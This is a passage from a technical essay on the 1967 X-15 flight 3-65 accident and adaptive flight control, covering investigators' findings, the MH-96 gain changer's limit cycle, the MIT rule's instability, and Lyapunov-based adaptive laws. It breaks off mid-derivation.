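The board's two main recommendations were to give the control room a heading indicator, fed by data from the aircraft, and to have doctors test future X-15 pilots for sensitivity of the labyrinth, the balance organ of the inner ear. NASA installed a control room display that showed heading, pitch, roll, sideslip and angle of attack. Sources disagree about who drew a third lesson, that one instrument should not serve two purposes. Merlin and colleagues list it among the board's conclusions, but according to NASA's history, engineers drew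 it themselves.

"Vertigo" here means a pilot's false sense of position or motion. Every X-15 pilot could expect some during the climb, because strong acceleration with the nose high feels like pitching further up. For most pilots it stopped when the engine shut down, but Adams had said that his lasted until re-entry. Doctors had also found "extremely abnormal" results in his inner-ear tests when he applied to be an astronaut. One such test measures how long a person's eyes keep flicking from side to side after a spinning chair stops.

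Lieutenant Colonel Robert Matejka, the board's flight surgeon, used this history to explain why Adams did not notice his true heading, which three other instruments and the view outside all showed. The misreading alone does not explain this. Matejka suggested that a pilot fighting vertigo may fix on a single instrument. If Adams did so, and had forgotten that its reading now meant something different, his actions make sense.

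Merlin and colleagues accept that Adams probably had an illusion of this kind, but they reject the advice on screening. Adams had felt it on earlier flights, recognized it and landed safely. The eye test was also a poor predictor. The Army had once required the flicking to last between 16 and 36 seconds, and many candidates it turned away became excellent pilots in other countries' air services. They think a clearer display would have done far more good than a medical test. That seems right for prevention, since a mode marker on the instrument would have helped Adams whether or not he had vertigo.

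### The review of 2014

NASA's Engineering and Safety Center re-examined the accident in 2014, partly because companies were planning new craft that would fly similar paths. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only accident that killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The reviewers gave the wingtip probe much more weight than the board had. The board treated the electrical disturbance as a burden on the pilot and the controller. According to Barshi and colleagues, the disturbance "precipitated the accident", and the underlying cause was that management had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment. The rules exempted the probe because it was not "flight critical". Its motor was an ordinary commercial product, and the engineers who fitted it lacked the original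 specifications, which would have revealed the high voltage. In NASA's summary, Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, blames complacency that grew over years of successful flights. Earlier accounts say only that the disturbance "probably" came from the probe. This part of the review is still convincing, because the path from the noise to the disarmed rockets is well documented and a vacuum chamber test would probably have exposed the arcing.

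The reviewers found no evidence that vertigo had disoriented Adams during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres, and they called the board's suggestion of vertigo speculation. They attributed his errors to his very high workload and the long periods in which he had no reliable control. Their finding does not clearly extend to the minute after he took the left-hand stick, when he misread the bar. Vertigo may have contributed then, but the record is inconclusive, and habit and overload are enough to explain the mistake.

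Barshi and colleagues also took a less favourable view of the instruments than the board did. The board found that the instruments had read correctly, and the film supports that finding on attitude. But malfunction lights were on for the system that supplied several of Adams's readings, and he had no reliable backup at high altitude, so he could not know which readings to trust. Barshi and colleagues therefore give the immediate cause as a failure, in both the aircraft's design and ground control, to warn him that his controls and data might be faulty. They list errors by Adams among the contributing factors, including forgetting to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick.

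Their most contentious conclusion is that the flight could "very likely" have been saved if the controllers had aborted it when the signs of malfunction were clear. The engine had already shut down when Adams reported the malfunction lights, so an abort could not have stopped the X-15 from coasting into space, to about 266,000 feet. But the controllers could have cancelled the experiments, and with them the wing-rocking, the tracking task and the display's precision mode. Adams would then have had about two minutes with nothing to do but line up for re-entry.

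That would probably have been enough, but the case for an abort was less obvious at the time than it looks in a list of warnings, because X-15 crews were used to faults. On his third flight, Adams lost cabin pressure and then his inertial computer, and still landed safely at Edwards.

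## Did the adaptive part of the controller cause the crash?

The evidence suggests that the controller's self-adjustment was necessary for the aircraft's break-up, but so were several other things. Electrical noise started the accident, and Adams's misreading of his display turned a drift in heading into a spin. After the spin ended, an oscillation of the tail surfaces broke up the aircraft. The dispute is whether that oscillation needed a self-adjusting controller, or whether a fixed-gain X-15 with the same slow actuators would also have broken up.

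The gain changer had already done harm before the spin by lowering the gains in response to the noise, which disarmed the automatic rockets. In a fixed-gain X-15, the same noise would not have lowered the gains. Barshi and colleagues list as a contributing factor that the design of the gain control let a fault in the system interfere with the pilot's control. But the decision to use the gain as a switch for the rockets was at least as much to blame, because Honeywell could have kept the gain changer and armed the rockets another way.

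After the spin, the gain was wrong in the opposite direction.

### A large, slow oscillation

Thompson and Welsh describe the final motion of the tail as a sawtooth, moving 20 degrees from one extreme to the other at the rate limit of 26 degrees per second. Each sweep therefore took 0.77 seconds and a full cycle about 1.5 seconds, or about 0.65 cycles per second. The oscillation began 17 seconds before the break-up, long enough for about 11 cycles.

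The surfaces evidently turned back before they reached the limit of their travel, so their speed set the size of the oscillation. The sawtooth shape suggests this, because a surface that hits a stop stays there until the command reverses, which would leave flat tops on the recording. The 20-degree swing is also less than the 30 degrees (15 either side of trim) that the servo could command. Barshi and colleagues, however, describe the surfaces as swinging to the limit of their travel.

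This oscillation, at 0.65 cycles per second, was much slower than the tremor the gain changer was built to detect, which on the F-101 had been four cycles per second. That may be one reason the pitch gain stayed high. Thompson and Welsh say that the instability itself prevented the gain changer from lowering the gain as the air thickened. If the band-pass filter was centred on a few cycles per second, it would have blocked most of the signal from this slower oscillation. With the electronics saturated as well, the gain changer could have responded as if there were no oscillation, even though the tail was swinging through 20 degrees.

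### How a rate limit adds delay

Suppose the controller commands a smooth back-and-forth movement of A degrees each way at 0.65 cycles per second. The commanded position changes fastest as it passes through the middle, at 2π × 0.65 × A, or about 4.1A degrees per second. An actuator limited to 26 degrees per second can keep up if A is no more than 6.4 degrees.

With a larger demand the surface falls behind. Once A exceeds about 12 degrees, the surface moves at full speed all the time and covers 10 degrees each way, however much more the controller demands. It turns back only when it meets the demand, which by then is already on its way down. If φ is the resulting lag, counting a full cycle as 360 degrees, then

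cos φ = 10 / A

| Demand each way | Surface movement each way | Lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 6° | none | none |
| 12° | 10° | 34° | 0.14 s |
| 20° | 10° | 60° | 0.26 s |
| 40° | 10° | 76° | 0.32 s |

Above 12 degrees, then, a larger demand moves the surface no further but makes it move later. (The servo could not actually command 20 or 40 degrees. But cutting off the top of the demand at 15 degrees does not change the moment when the surface turns back, so the lag is the same.)

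### Describing functions

Ordinary stability analysis assumes that doubling a signal doubles the response, which is not true of an actuator at its rate limit. The classical method for handling this is describing-function analysis. According to NASA's article on the 2014 review, engineers developed it in the early twentieth century, partly to make up for the limited computers of the time. The method treats the actuator as a component whose gain and lag depend on the size of the oscillation. To find them, the engineer assumes a sine-wave input, keeps the part of the output at the same frequency and ignores the faster overtones. This is a fair approximation if the rest of the loop, including the heavy aircraft, responds only weakly to the overtones.

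For the actuator above, the lag is φ. The gain is about 8.1/A, because a triangular wave that swings 10 degrees each way has a fundamental sine component with an amplitude of 8.1 degrees. An oscillation can sustain itself if it returns from a trip around the control loop with the same amplitude and phase.

The simple loop used earlier to define critical gain, with its fixed delay of one sixteenth of a second, shows how this works. Feedback reverses the sign of the motion, which accounts for half a cycle. The aircraft's rate of rotation lags the surface by a quarter of a cycle, because the rate keeps building while the surface is deflected. Delays must provide the last quarter, or 90 degrees. In a small oscillation the actuator keeps up, so all 90 degrees come from the fixed delay. The period is then four sixteenths of a second, which gives the familiar frequency of four cycles per second.

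At 0.65 cycles per second, the same fixed delay adds only 15 degrees of phase lag. The rate limit has to add the other 75, which, according to the table, it does when the demand is about 40 degrees each way. The actuator's effective gain is then 8.1/40, or about 0.2. For the swing to stay the same size, the product of control effectiveness and gain, LK, has to be 4.1/0.2, or about 20, which is below this loop's critical value of 25.

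The same loop can therefore have a small oscillation at four cycles per second or a large one at 0.65, and the large one can continue even when the gain is only four fifths of the critical value. At that gain, smaller oscillations die out and larger ones grow. A controller could pass every test with small commands and still go into a violent oscillation after a large one. Thompson and Welsh say that a command from either the pilot or the MH-96 set off the final oscillation, which is consistent with this explanation, although at maximum gain a smaller command may have been enough. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real pitch loop also included a lead network and the aircraft's own tendency to point into the wind.

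The 2014 reviewers used describing functions to study the oscillation on Adams's flight. Jeb Orr told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation "may not have found this case". Each simulation run starts from one set of conditions, so it shows the large oscillation only if those conditions include a big enough disturbance and a high enough gain. A describing function gives the oscillation's size and frequency directly.

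This mathematics doesn't require a self-adjusting gain. On the first X-15 flight in 1959, more than two years before the MH-96 flew, the pilot and the aircraft got into an oscillation with the actuators at their rate limit. X-15s with the fixed-gain system also had small limit cycles, mostly in roll, when they flew at high dynamic pressure with high damper gains.

### Where investigators put the blame

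In 1970, Thompson and Welsh wrote that the adaptive concept was not solely to blame for the loss, pointing also to the slow actuators, the shared tail surfaces and the mechanical stick. But they said the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. They thought the MH-96 did what its designers had built it to do, but that the designers had not considered this "unique combination of conditions and pilot response".

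The combination was less unusual than that suggests. The spin was new, but the failure that followed it had precedents. NASA's engineers had seen the gain run far above its critical value on at least one earlier flight, with loss of roll control. Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's "known tendency" to go into limit cycles at or near maximum gain as a contributing factor.

NASA's 1971 report gives the gain a larger role. It lists operation above critical gain among the system's disadvantages, which led to divergent motions because of mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation. It also cites the way Honeywell's electronics were joined to an existing mechanical system as a cause. On this account, excessive gain was one of several causes, but it made the others dangerous because it let the system saturate more easily.

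The sources also differ on how the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh say that the tail's movement started the pitching and kept it going. According to the 1971 report, the aircraft was already moving in pitch, roll and yaw when it came out of the spin, and the loss of damping and control allowed those motions to persist until the structure failed. Barshi and colleagues agree with Thompson and Welsh, and attribute the destruction to loads from the limit cycle that the MH-96 induced.

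The pitching could have grown more violent even if the tail was not driving it, because the air was thickening. If dynamic pressure rose at a steady percentage rate between the end of the spin and the break-up, it was about 270 pounds per square foot when the limit cycle began, and it then rose almost fivefold. In an undamped swing, the angle shrinks slowly as the air thickens, but the load still grows as roughly the three-quarters power of dynamic pressure. The loads would therefore have about tripled with nothing driving the motion. The thickening air and the tail probably both contributed.

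The 2014 review says that the MH-96's limit cycle destroyed the aircraft, but it lists the system only among the contributing factors. Its two "causal factors" are the failure to test experimental equipment and the failure to warn Adams. These statements are consistent if the list is meant to identify what an organization should have done differently. Orr told NASA that engineers had considered the limit cycle benign when they looked at the control system alone, and that it caused an accident because it combined with other failures. Orr and colleagues describe the loss of control as "inevitable" after the electrical, control and instrument failures had affected the pilot's decisions.

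Much of the disagreement is therefore about which necessary condition should be called the cause. All of these accounts concern Honeywell's gain changer, not the MIT rule, which had no part in the crash.

### What would have prevented the break-up?

Dennehy and colleagues describe the flight as the only one on which a single pilot lost control of a crewed entry vehicle at hypersonic speed. Because there is no comparable case, any answer must rely on calculation and simulation.

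Preventing the oscillation would have saved Adams only if he could then have pulled out of the dive, and he had enough height to do so. He was at about 120,000 feet. At about 4,300 feet per second, levelling off from a 45-degree dive with an average pull of 4 g across the flight path takes about 26 seconds and 42,000 feet. Adams would have lost more height than that, because he would have needed a few seconds to roll upright first and the thin air would have limited how hard he could pull at the start.

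Thompson and Welsh believed that faster actuators would have prevented the problem. To follow a demand of 15 degrees each way at 0.65 cycles per second, the surfaces would have had to move at about 61 degrees per second, more than twice their limit. Faster actuators would have helped at gains just below critical, where doubling the rate limit doubles the disturbance needed to start a large oscillation. Above the critical gain, however, the loop is unstable even for small movements. Faster actuators would have let the oscillation grow larger there before the rate limit took effect, unless the actuators also responded with less delay.

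They say the same of separate surfaces for pitch and roll, and this also seems too strong. Separate surfaces would have left Adams with roll control, which he badly needed because he was upside down. But the pitch gain would still have been at its maximum as the air thickened, and the pitch surfaces could still have oscillated. The largest recorded loads were vertical, so they came mainly from pitching.

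The third suggestion, a purely electrical stick, would have limited the pilot's commands to what the electronics could handle. But the aircraft's fast rotation also helped mask the servo oscillation during the spin, and the gyroscopes would still have measured that rotation.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick, as he was supposed to. They are almost certainly right, since a disengaged controller cannot drive the tail, but it is less clear that the aircraft would have survived. According to NASA's 1971 report, the MH-96 had to be extremely reliable because a re-entry from high altitude without artificial damping was unlikely to succeed. If the aircraft broke up because nothing damped the motions left over from the spin, switching off the dampers would not have helped.

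A low gain would have avoided both dangers. The MH-96's minimum gain was below the critical gain at dynamic pressures up to 1,600 pounds per square foot, and the dive reached only 1,300. At minimum gain, the aircraft would have had some damping throughout the dive without becoming unstable for small movements. If the critical gain varied inversely with dynamic pressure, the minimum gain would have been at most about a sixth of the critical gain when the limit cycle began and four fifths at the end. In the simple loop above, a large oscillation can just persist at four fifths of the critical gain, so the margin late in the dive might have been thin. But at the lower gain, the oscillation would probably never have started.

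This is the best evidence that self-adjustment was necessary for the break-up. In the final seconds the gain was stuck at its maximum, and a fixed gain of the same size would have made the tail oscillate just as badly. But no designer would have chosen a fixed gain that high for an aircraft that also flew fast in thick air. The MH-96 could have such a high gain only because the gain changer was supposed to lower it in time.

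Thompson and Welsh also doubted that the high gain was worthwhile. Fixed-gain dampers had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and if one gain was not enough, designers could schedule the gain or provide several fixed levels. They advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a simpler one. A fixed-gain X-15 could still have spun, but its gain would not have risen during the spin.

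Adams could also have lowered the gain by hand. After the accident, engineers simulated lowering it, either automatically or by the pilot, and the results seem to have shown that this would have helped. The MH-96's control panel was at the front of the cockpit, where the pilot could monitor it. But Adams had only seven seconds between the end of the spin and the start of the limit cycle, and he was upside down in a steep dive. Thompson and Welsh give the severe motions, the g forces, and the lack of any sign in the cockpit of a control system problem as possible reasons why he did not act.

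## Why could gradient-based adaptation make a stable system unstable?

The MIT rule moves a controller's settings in the direction that would reduce the squared error if the aircraft responded at once. Real aircraft take time to respond, and this lag can make the adjustments oscillate more and more widely, even when the aircraft is stable at every fixed setting. The MH-96 on Adams's X-15 did not use this rule.

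### The rule and its derivation

Whitaker, Osburn and Kezer, the MIT engineers usually credited with the rule, wanted to improve the performance of aircraft in which the only unknown was a gain that depended on dynamic pressure. Mareels (1986), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*, analyses the simplest version. The controller multiplies the pilot's command u by an adjustable gain θ and passes the result to the plant, the system being controlled. The reference model receives the original command u. The error is e = y − y_m, where y is the plant's output and y_m is the model's.

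Take half the squared error, J = ½e², as the measure of bad performance. Moving θ down its gradient gives

dθ/dt = −g ∂J/∂θ = −g e ∂e/∂θ

where g is the adaptation rate. The factor ∂e/∂θ is called the sensitivity, and it is the amount by which the error would differ if the gain had been slightly higher. If the error is positive and a higher gain would have made it larger, the gain falls.

Nobody can measure the sensitivity directly. It equals the plant's response to the bare command, but the plant only ever receives the command multiplied by θ. The MIT group used the model's output as a substitute. If the model is good, its output has the same shape as the missing signal and differs only by a constant positive factor, which g can absorb. The rule that engineers could build was therefore

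dθ/dt = −g (y − y_m) y_m

They had understandable reasons to trust the rule, but each depended on a condition. The gain sits in front of the plant and outside any feedback loop, so a stable plant stays stable at every fixed value of θ, and a wrong gain only makes the response too large or too small. This is assured only while the gain isn't changing. The rule also pushes the gain towards a smaller error and stops pushing when the error is zero, but this is assured only if the error responds to the gain immediately.

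### A worked example

Suppose the plant obeys

y″ + y′ + y = θu

with time in seconds. Engineers write this plant as 1/(s² + s + 1), where s stands for differentiation. Its damping ratio is 0.5, which X-15 pilots called deadbeat, so on its own it settles almost at once. Let the reference model be identical, which makes the correct gain exactly 1.

The pilot now holds a constant command u. Once the model has settled, y_m equals u, and the rule becomes

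dθ/dt = −g u (y − u)

Differentiating the plant's equation and substituting this for dθ/dt gives

y‴ + y″ + y′ = −g u² (y − u)

The solutions are built from terms of the form e^(st), where s is a root of the characteristic equation

s³ + s² + s + gu² = 0

A disturbance dies away only if all three roots have negative real parts. For a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c with positive coefficients, the Routh–Hurwitz test (a standard result) says that this happens when ab is greater than c. Here a and b are both 1, so the system is stable when

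gu² < 1

With an adaptation rate of 0.1, the largest safe command is √10, or about 3.16.

| Command u | gu² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | The error falls smoothly, to 37% of its size every 9 seconds |
| 3 | 0.9 | The output oscillates, and each cycle is 16% smaller than the last |
| 3.5 | 1.225 | Each cycle is 35% larger than the last |
| 5 | 2.5 | Each cycle is more than three times as large as the last |

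The plant, the rule and the adaptation rate are the same in every row. An engineer who tested this system with a command of 1 would see the gain settle, with no sign of instability. At a command of 3.5, the gain and the output would swing more and more widely until some part of the hardware reached its limit.

The command has such a strong effect because it enters twice, first when the plant receives θu and again when the rule multiplies the error by the model's output, which is also u. Tripling the command therefore makes the adjustment nine times as strong. If the controls are k times as effective, the condition becomes gku² < 1, so an aircraft with this kind of controller would be closest to instability at high dynamic pressure, where k is largest.

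The plant in this example has no noise or limits, so the instability, unlike the MH-96's failures, does not depend on faulty or limited hardware.

### Delay in the adjusting loop

At the border, where gu² is exactly 1, the output swings steadily with a period of about 6.3 seconds. When the output rises through its correct value, the error is zero and the gain stops changing, but the gain is then at its highest point. The plant is still responding to that high gain, so the output keeps rising. The rule then lowers the gain for as long as the output is too high. By the time the output returns to its correct value, the gain is at its lowest point, as far below 1 as it was above 1 half a cycle earlier, and the output swings the other way.

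This is the same trouble that limits the gain of a roll damper. Adjusting the gain creates a second feedback loop, from gain to output to error and back to gain, and gu² determines how strongly that loop reacts. If the plant were nothing but a delay of τ seconds, the equation for the gain would be

d(θ − 1)/dt = −gu² (θ(t − τ) − 1)

which is the roll damper's equation with gu² in place of LK. It has the same limit, since oscillations grow once gu²τ exceeds π/2.

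Annaswamy and Fradkov place the harmful lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. In the worked example, all of the lag comes between adjusting the gain and seeing the effect. The loop behaves the same either way, because only the total lag around it matters.

Averaging the gradient over the recent past to smooth it adds lag. Mareels analysed two such versions of the rule, one with a fixed time window and one in which older errors gradually lose their weight, and found that both have smaller stability margins than the original, which uses the gradient's value at each instant. For example, the plant 1/(s + 1) is stable under the original rule for every constant command and every adaptation rate, but if the weight of past errors fades with a time constant of one second, it becomes unstable when gu² exceeds 2.

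Gradient descent on a fixed set of data has no such loop. Suppose an engineer has a list of recorded inputs and outputs and wants the gain that fits them best. The squared error on those records depends only on the present value of θ, and not on the values that θ had a few seconds ago. If θ moves continuously down the gradient, then

dJ/dt = −g (∂J/∂θ)²

which is never positive, so the error cannot grow. A computer that takes finite steps can overshoot, but small enough steps always cure that. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that similar gradient rules were central to pattern recognition in the same years. There, changing the classifier's settings did not change the examples it had to classify. In flight, the error at any moment comes partly from earlier gains, so the present gain can move in the right direction for an error that is already out of date.

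### Trials and stability charts

The MIT group had flown its method on an F-94, but the rule's failures in practice are poorly documented. According to Mareels, trials "with aircraft dynamics" produced an instability that nobody had predicted and a "loss of face and confidence in ad hoc adaptive control". Mareels names no aircraft and gives no date, and the trials could equally have been simulations or flights. Mareels was also writing almost thirty years after the rule was introduced, and concedes that its reputation may come partly from folklore. The instability probably killed nobody, since NASA's reviewers in 2014 knew of no fatal accident with an adaptive flight controller except Adams's.

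Theorists meanwhile tried to work out when the rule could be trusted. In 1963 Donalson and Leondes published engineering assumptions that the plant's unknown gain should change slowly compared with both the plant's own response and the adjustment of θ, and that the adjustment should be fast compared with the effect of the command on the error. *Analysis and design of model-reference adaptive control systems* (White, 1966) gave methods for calculating how a system of Whitaker's type responds to a ramp or a roughly sinusoidal command. White had to simplify the equations separately for each input, so a result for one command did not carry over to another.

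D. J. G. James published a stability chart in the *AIAA Journal* in 1971, and Mareels later computed an equivalent one. The plant is a simple lag,

y′ = a(θu − y)

and the model matches it perfectly. With a constant command, the characteristic equation is s² + as + agu² = 0, which is stable for any adaptation rate and any size of command. On the evidence of constant commands, then, this system looks completely safe.

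The chart plots the adaptation rate against the frequency of a sine-wave command. For very slow commands, the safe rate has no upper limit. Near the frequency a, at which the plant lags by an eighth of a cycle, the largest safe rate drops sharply, and the border between stable and unstable settings becomes very irregular.

Mareels attributes this to resonance, and compares the chart with that of the Mathieu equation, which describes, for example, a pendulum whose pivot moves up and down. At some frequencies, that movement adds energy to the pendulum and makes small swings grow. In the adaptive system, the sine wave repeatedly strengthens and weakens the adjusting loop, which can make small errors in the gain grow in the same way. Mathematicians have studied the Mathieu equation since 1868 and still draw its chart numerically. For the MIT rule, Mareels likewise had to solve the equations over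 a full period and check whether any small disturbance had grown by the end. Even for this very simple plant, there is no simple formula like gu² < 1 for the border.

### When slow adaptation is safe

At the bottom of the chart, where adaptation is slow, the system is stable at every frequency. Mareels and four colleagues used a method called averaging to explain why in a paper presented in Lund in July 1986.

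If g is small, the gain hardly changes during one cycle of the command. The plant's output is then close to θw, where w is the output that it would give with a gain of exactly 1. Substituting this into the rule gives

dθ/dt ≈ −g (θ w y_m − y_m²)

The products w y_m and y_m² fluctuate quickly, but a slowly changing gain responds only to their averages over time. Call these averages α and β. Then

dθ/dt ≈ −g (αθ − β)

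The gain converges exponentially to β/α if α is positive and diverges if α is negative. Mareels proved that the real system does the same, apart from a small error in the final gain, whenever g is below some positive limit.

In the worked example with a command of 1, α and β are both 1, so averaging predicts that the error shrinks to 37% of its value every 10 seconds, close to the exact figure of 9 seconds. With a command of 3.5, averaging still predicts stability, but this is wrong because the limit on g has fallen from 1 to 0.08, and a rate of 0.1 is no longer slow. Mareels shows more generally that the permitted rate falls roughly as the square of the command, so a designer cannot tell from g alone whether adaptation is slow.

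One remedy is to divide the adaptation rate by a measure of signal size. Annaswamy and Fradkov include such a normalizing factor in their general form of later adaptive laws. Replacing g in the worked example with g/(1 + y_m²) changes the quantity that must stay below 1 to gu²/(1 + u²). This is always less than g, so a rate of 0.1 is stable for every constant command.

Normalization cannot help if α is negative. For a sine-wave command, α is positive only if the plant and the model are less than a quarter of a cycle out of phase. When the mismatch is larger, the model's output, which the rule uses in place of the sensitivity, has the wrong sign on average. The rule then moves the gain up the gradient, and slower adaptation reduces the speed of that movement without changing its direction.

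Mareels illustrates this with a designer who overestimates the plant's delay by one second. The plant and model are identical simple lags, except that the model's output comes a second late. For a command with a period between about 1.3 and 4 seconds, that delay is between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle, and the system is unstable however small g is. Real commands mix many frequencies, and each contributes to α according to its strength and the mismatch at that frequency. The same controller could therefore be stable with a pilot who moves the stick gently and unstable with one who makes quick corrections.

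Stability does not guarantee good performance either. Mareels proved that when the model and plant differ in shape, the MIT rule generally settles on a gain higher than the one that minimizes the average squared error. For example, if the model in the last example is a second late and the command has a period of 8 seconds, the mismatch is an eighth of a cycle and the system is stable. The formulas for α and β then give a final gain of 1.41, twice the best value of 0.71. The remaining error is as large as the model's output, so the controller would do just as well with a gain of zero. The rule can miss the minimum because the designer has replaced the true sensitivity with the model's output.

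The chart has a second safe region, where the command changes slowly and the adaptation can be faster. Donalson and Leondes had this case in mind, and Mareels proved that the adaptation works here if the system would be stable with the command frozen at any of the values it takes. In the worked example, gu² must stay below 1 throughout. Differences between plant and model at high frequencies then do little harm, because a slow command hardly excites them.

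Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) had already derived conditions for slow adaptation in a wider class of adaptive systems. Their analysis approximates a system near its desired behaviour, so it applies only if the controller starts close enough to the correct settings. In the version of the MIT rule that Mareels studied, the gain enters the equations linearly, and the results hold for any starting gain.

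Slow adaptation is a serious limitation for a fast aircraft, because the gain has to adapt more slowly than the plant responds but faster than the control effectiveness changes. The X-15's tail effectiveness could change tenfold in about 17 seconds during re-entry. A gain that needed 9 seconds to remove two thirds of its error, as in the stable case above, would lag badly behind that change. A plant that responds faster than the one in the example allows faster adaptation, but the designer would still need to know roughly how large and quick the pilot's commands would be.

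Engineers in the 1960s had Donalson and Leondes's rules of thumb but no proof of when they held. By the time Mareels provided that proof, adaptive control had largely moved to laws derived from stability proofs, following Parks's repair of the MIT rule in 1966.

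## How did stability proofs change adaptive control?

The MIT group wrote down an adaptive law that looked sensible and left the question of its stability for later. In the 1960s several engineers instead began with a condition that guarantees stability and chose the adaptive law to satisfy it. They used a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov had published in 1892, though American control engineers took it up only in the 1960s, as Lavretsky notes in *Adaptive Control* (2024).

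### Lyapunov's method

A marble released in a bowl with some friction may follow a complicated path, but its energy never increases. We therefore know, without calculating the path, that it can never climb above its starting height.

A Lyapunov function generalizes the idea of energy to systems that may have no suitable physical energy. It is a quantity V that depends on the system's state, equals zero at the desired state and is positive everywhere else. If V never increases while the system runs, the state must stay in the region where V is no larger than it was at the start. There is no general recipe for finding such a function, and failing to find one does not prove that the system is unstable.

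### Deriving an adaptive law

Suppose the plant obeys

y′ = −y + kθu

where u is the pilot's command, θ is the adjustable gain and k is the control effectiveness. The designer does not know k, only that it is positive and constant. The reference model is y_m′ = −y_m + u, so the correct gain is 1/k. Write e = y − y_m for the tracking error and p = θ − 1/k for the parameter error. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

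e′ = −e + kpu

Both the response and the gain can be wrong, so V should count both:

V = e²/2 + kp²/(2g)

Here g is the adaptation rate, which can be any positive number. Differentiating V and substituting for e′ gives

V′ = −e² + kp(eu + p′/g)

The first term can only lower V. The second could have either sign, and the controller cannot calculate it, because k and p are unknown. But the designer is free to choose p′, and one choice makes the bracket zero:

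p′ = −geu

The correct gain is constant, so θ changes at the same rate as p, and the controller can follow this law by setting θ′ = −geu. It needs only the error and the command, both of which it can measure. What remains is

V′ = −e²

and V therefore never increases, whatever the adaptation rate and however the pilot moves the stick.

For this plant the MIT rule would be θ′ = −gey_m, so the new law differs only in using the command in place of the model's output. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) draws a two-gain version of each law as a block diagram, and the diagrams match except for extra filters on the MIT rule's signals. Under a constant command the two laws agree once the model has settled, but they differ when the command varies. James's chart showed that a sine-wave command could destabilize the MIT rule even with a plant this simple. No bounded command can destabilize the new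 law, and this can be proved in one line, without a numerical search.

The small change matters because a new gain cannot alter the error instantly, but it does instantly alter how fast the error is changing. Annaswamy and Fradkov show that the Lyapunov law is also a gradient rule, but it follows the gradient of a different quantity from the MIT rule's. In this example, that quantity is the rate of change of e²/2, plus e², which equals kpue. It responds to the gain without delay. They also call the MIT rule's squared error a partial Lyapunov function because it leaves out the parameter error.

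### What the proof guarantees

Suppose the tracking error starts at zero and the gain starts p₀ away from its correct value. Then V starts at kp₀²/(2g) and cannot rise, so the gain error never exceeds p₀ and the tracking error never exceeds p₀√(k/g). With k = 1, g = 4 and p₀ = 1, the tracking error never exceeds 0.5.

The tracking error also goes to zero, but proving this takes another step. V falls at the rate e² and cannot fall below zero, so the total of e² over all time is finite. A signal can have a finite total without going to zero. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of an endless series of equally tall spikes that narrow so quickly that their areas add up to a finite number. Barbalat's lemma excludes such cases if the signal cannot change arbitrarily fast. Here the slope of the error is −e + kpu, which is bounded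 as long as the command is, so the error goes to zero for every bounded command.

The proof does not say how the error gets there. With a constant command, the characteristic equation is

s² + s + gku² = 0

which is stable for every g and u. Take g = 0.1 and k = 1. A command of 1 produces no oscillation, and the error shrinks to 37% of its size every 9 seconds. With a command of 5 the response oscillates, but each cycle is 88% smaller than the last. At a command of 30 there are about three cycles every two seconds, and each is only 28% smaller than the last. Lindorff and Carroll (1972), in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, describe the same effect, in which larger commands weaken the damping of a system that by design cannot become unstable.

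Their survey also reports a remedy that Gilbart and Monopoli published in 1969. Besides the slowly accumulating part of the gain, the controller adds a part that responds to the error immediately, equal to −heu. For the example this changes the equation to

s² + (1 + hku²)s + gku² = 0

and V′ to −(1 + hku²)e², so damping now grows with the command. With h = 0.02, the response to a command of 30 no longer oscillates at all, and the error shrinks to 37% of its size about every ninth of a second. Engineers could thus use a Lyapunov function to improve a design as well as to certify it, but they had to notice the poor damping first, and the original proof gave no warning of it.

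### Persistent excitation

The parameter error p does not appear in V′ = −e², so V stops falling once the tracking error is zero, even if the gain is still wrong. This is clearest when the pilot leaves the stick at zero. The aircraft and the model both come to rest, the error vanishes, and θ keeps whatever value it has.

To learn the correct gain, the controller needs persistent excitation, meaning a command that keeps supplying information. For a single gain, this means that some window length T and some positive number α exist for which

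∫ u² dτ ≥ α

over every window of length T, however late it begins. A constant command other than zero is enough. For several parameters, u becomes a list of the signals that multiply them, and u² becomes a matrix. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the data at any one instant bear on only one combination of the parameters, so the signals must vary enough within each window to cover all the combinations.

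An example that Åström uses for simulations shows how a controller can match its model without finding the correct settings. The plant is y′ = −y + 0.5v, the controller sets v = θ₁u − θ₂y, and the model is y_m′ = −2y_m + 2u. The correct settings are θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2. But under a constant command, the final error is zero whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 2, so the adaptation could settle on θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0. The output would then match the model's until the pilot next moved the stick. At that point the aircraft would respond half as fast as it should, the error would return, and the adaptation would start again. A sine-wave command would remove the ambiguity because it provides enough information to determine two parameters, while a constant command provides enough for only one.

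Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good tracking does not require persistent excitation. They count this in favour of adaptive control because the guarantee holds before the controller has learned anything. That is an advantage in an aircraft, which has to be flyable from the start. But a controller that has tracked well for an hour of steady flight may still have the wrong settings for the next manoeuvre.

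A designer could add a test signal to give the controller data, but the signal would also disturb the flight. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 as dual control, in which every control action has to both steer the system and probe it. The MH-96 had no adaptive law of this kind, but its constant small oscillation served a similar purpose by giving the gain changer something to measure when the pilot wasn't moving the controls.

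### Strict positive realness

The derivation above fails for the plant 1/(s² + s + 1), the one that the MIT rule could make unstable. Its error equation is

e″ + e′ + e = kpu

The gain now affects e″ directly, and affects e′ and e only through e″, so a product of the error and the command no longer cancels the unwanted term in V′.

If the controller can also measure e′, there is a way out. Choose

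V = (3e² + 2ee′ + 2e′²)/2 + kp²/(2g)

which is positive unless everything in it is zero. The law

θ′ = −g(e + 2e′)u

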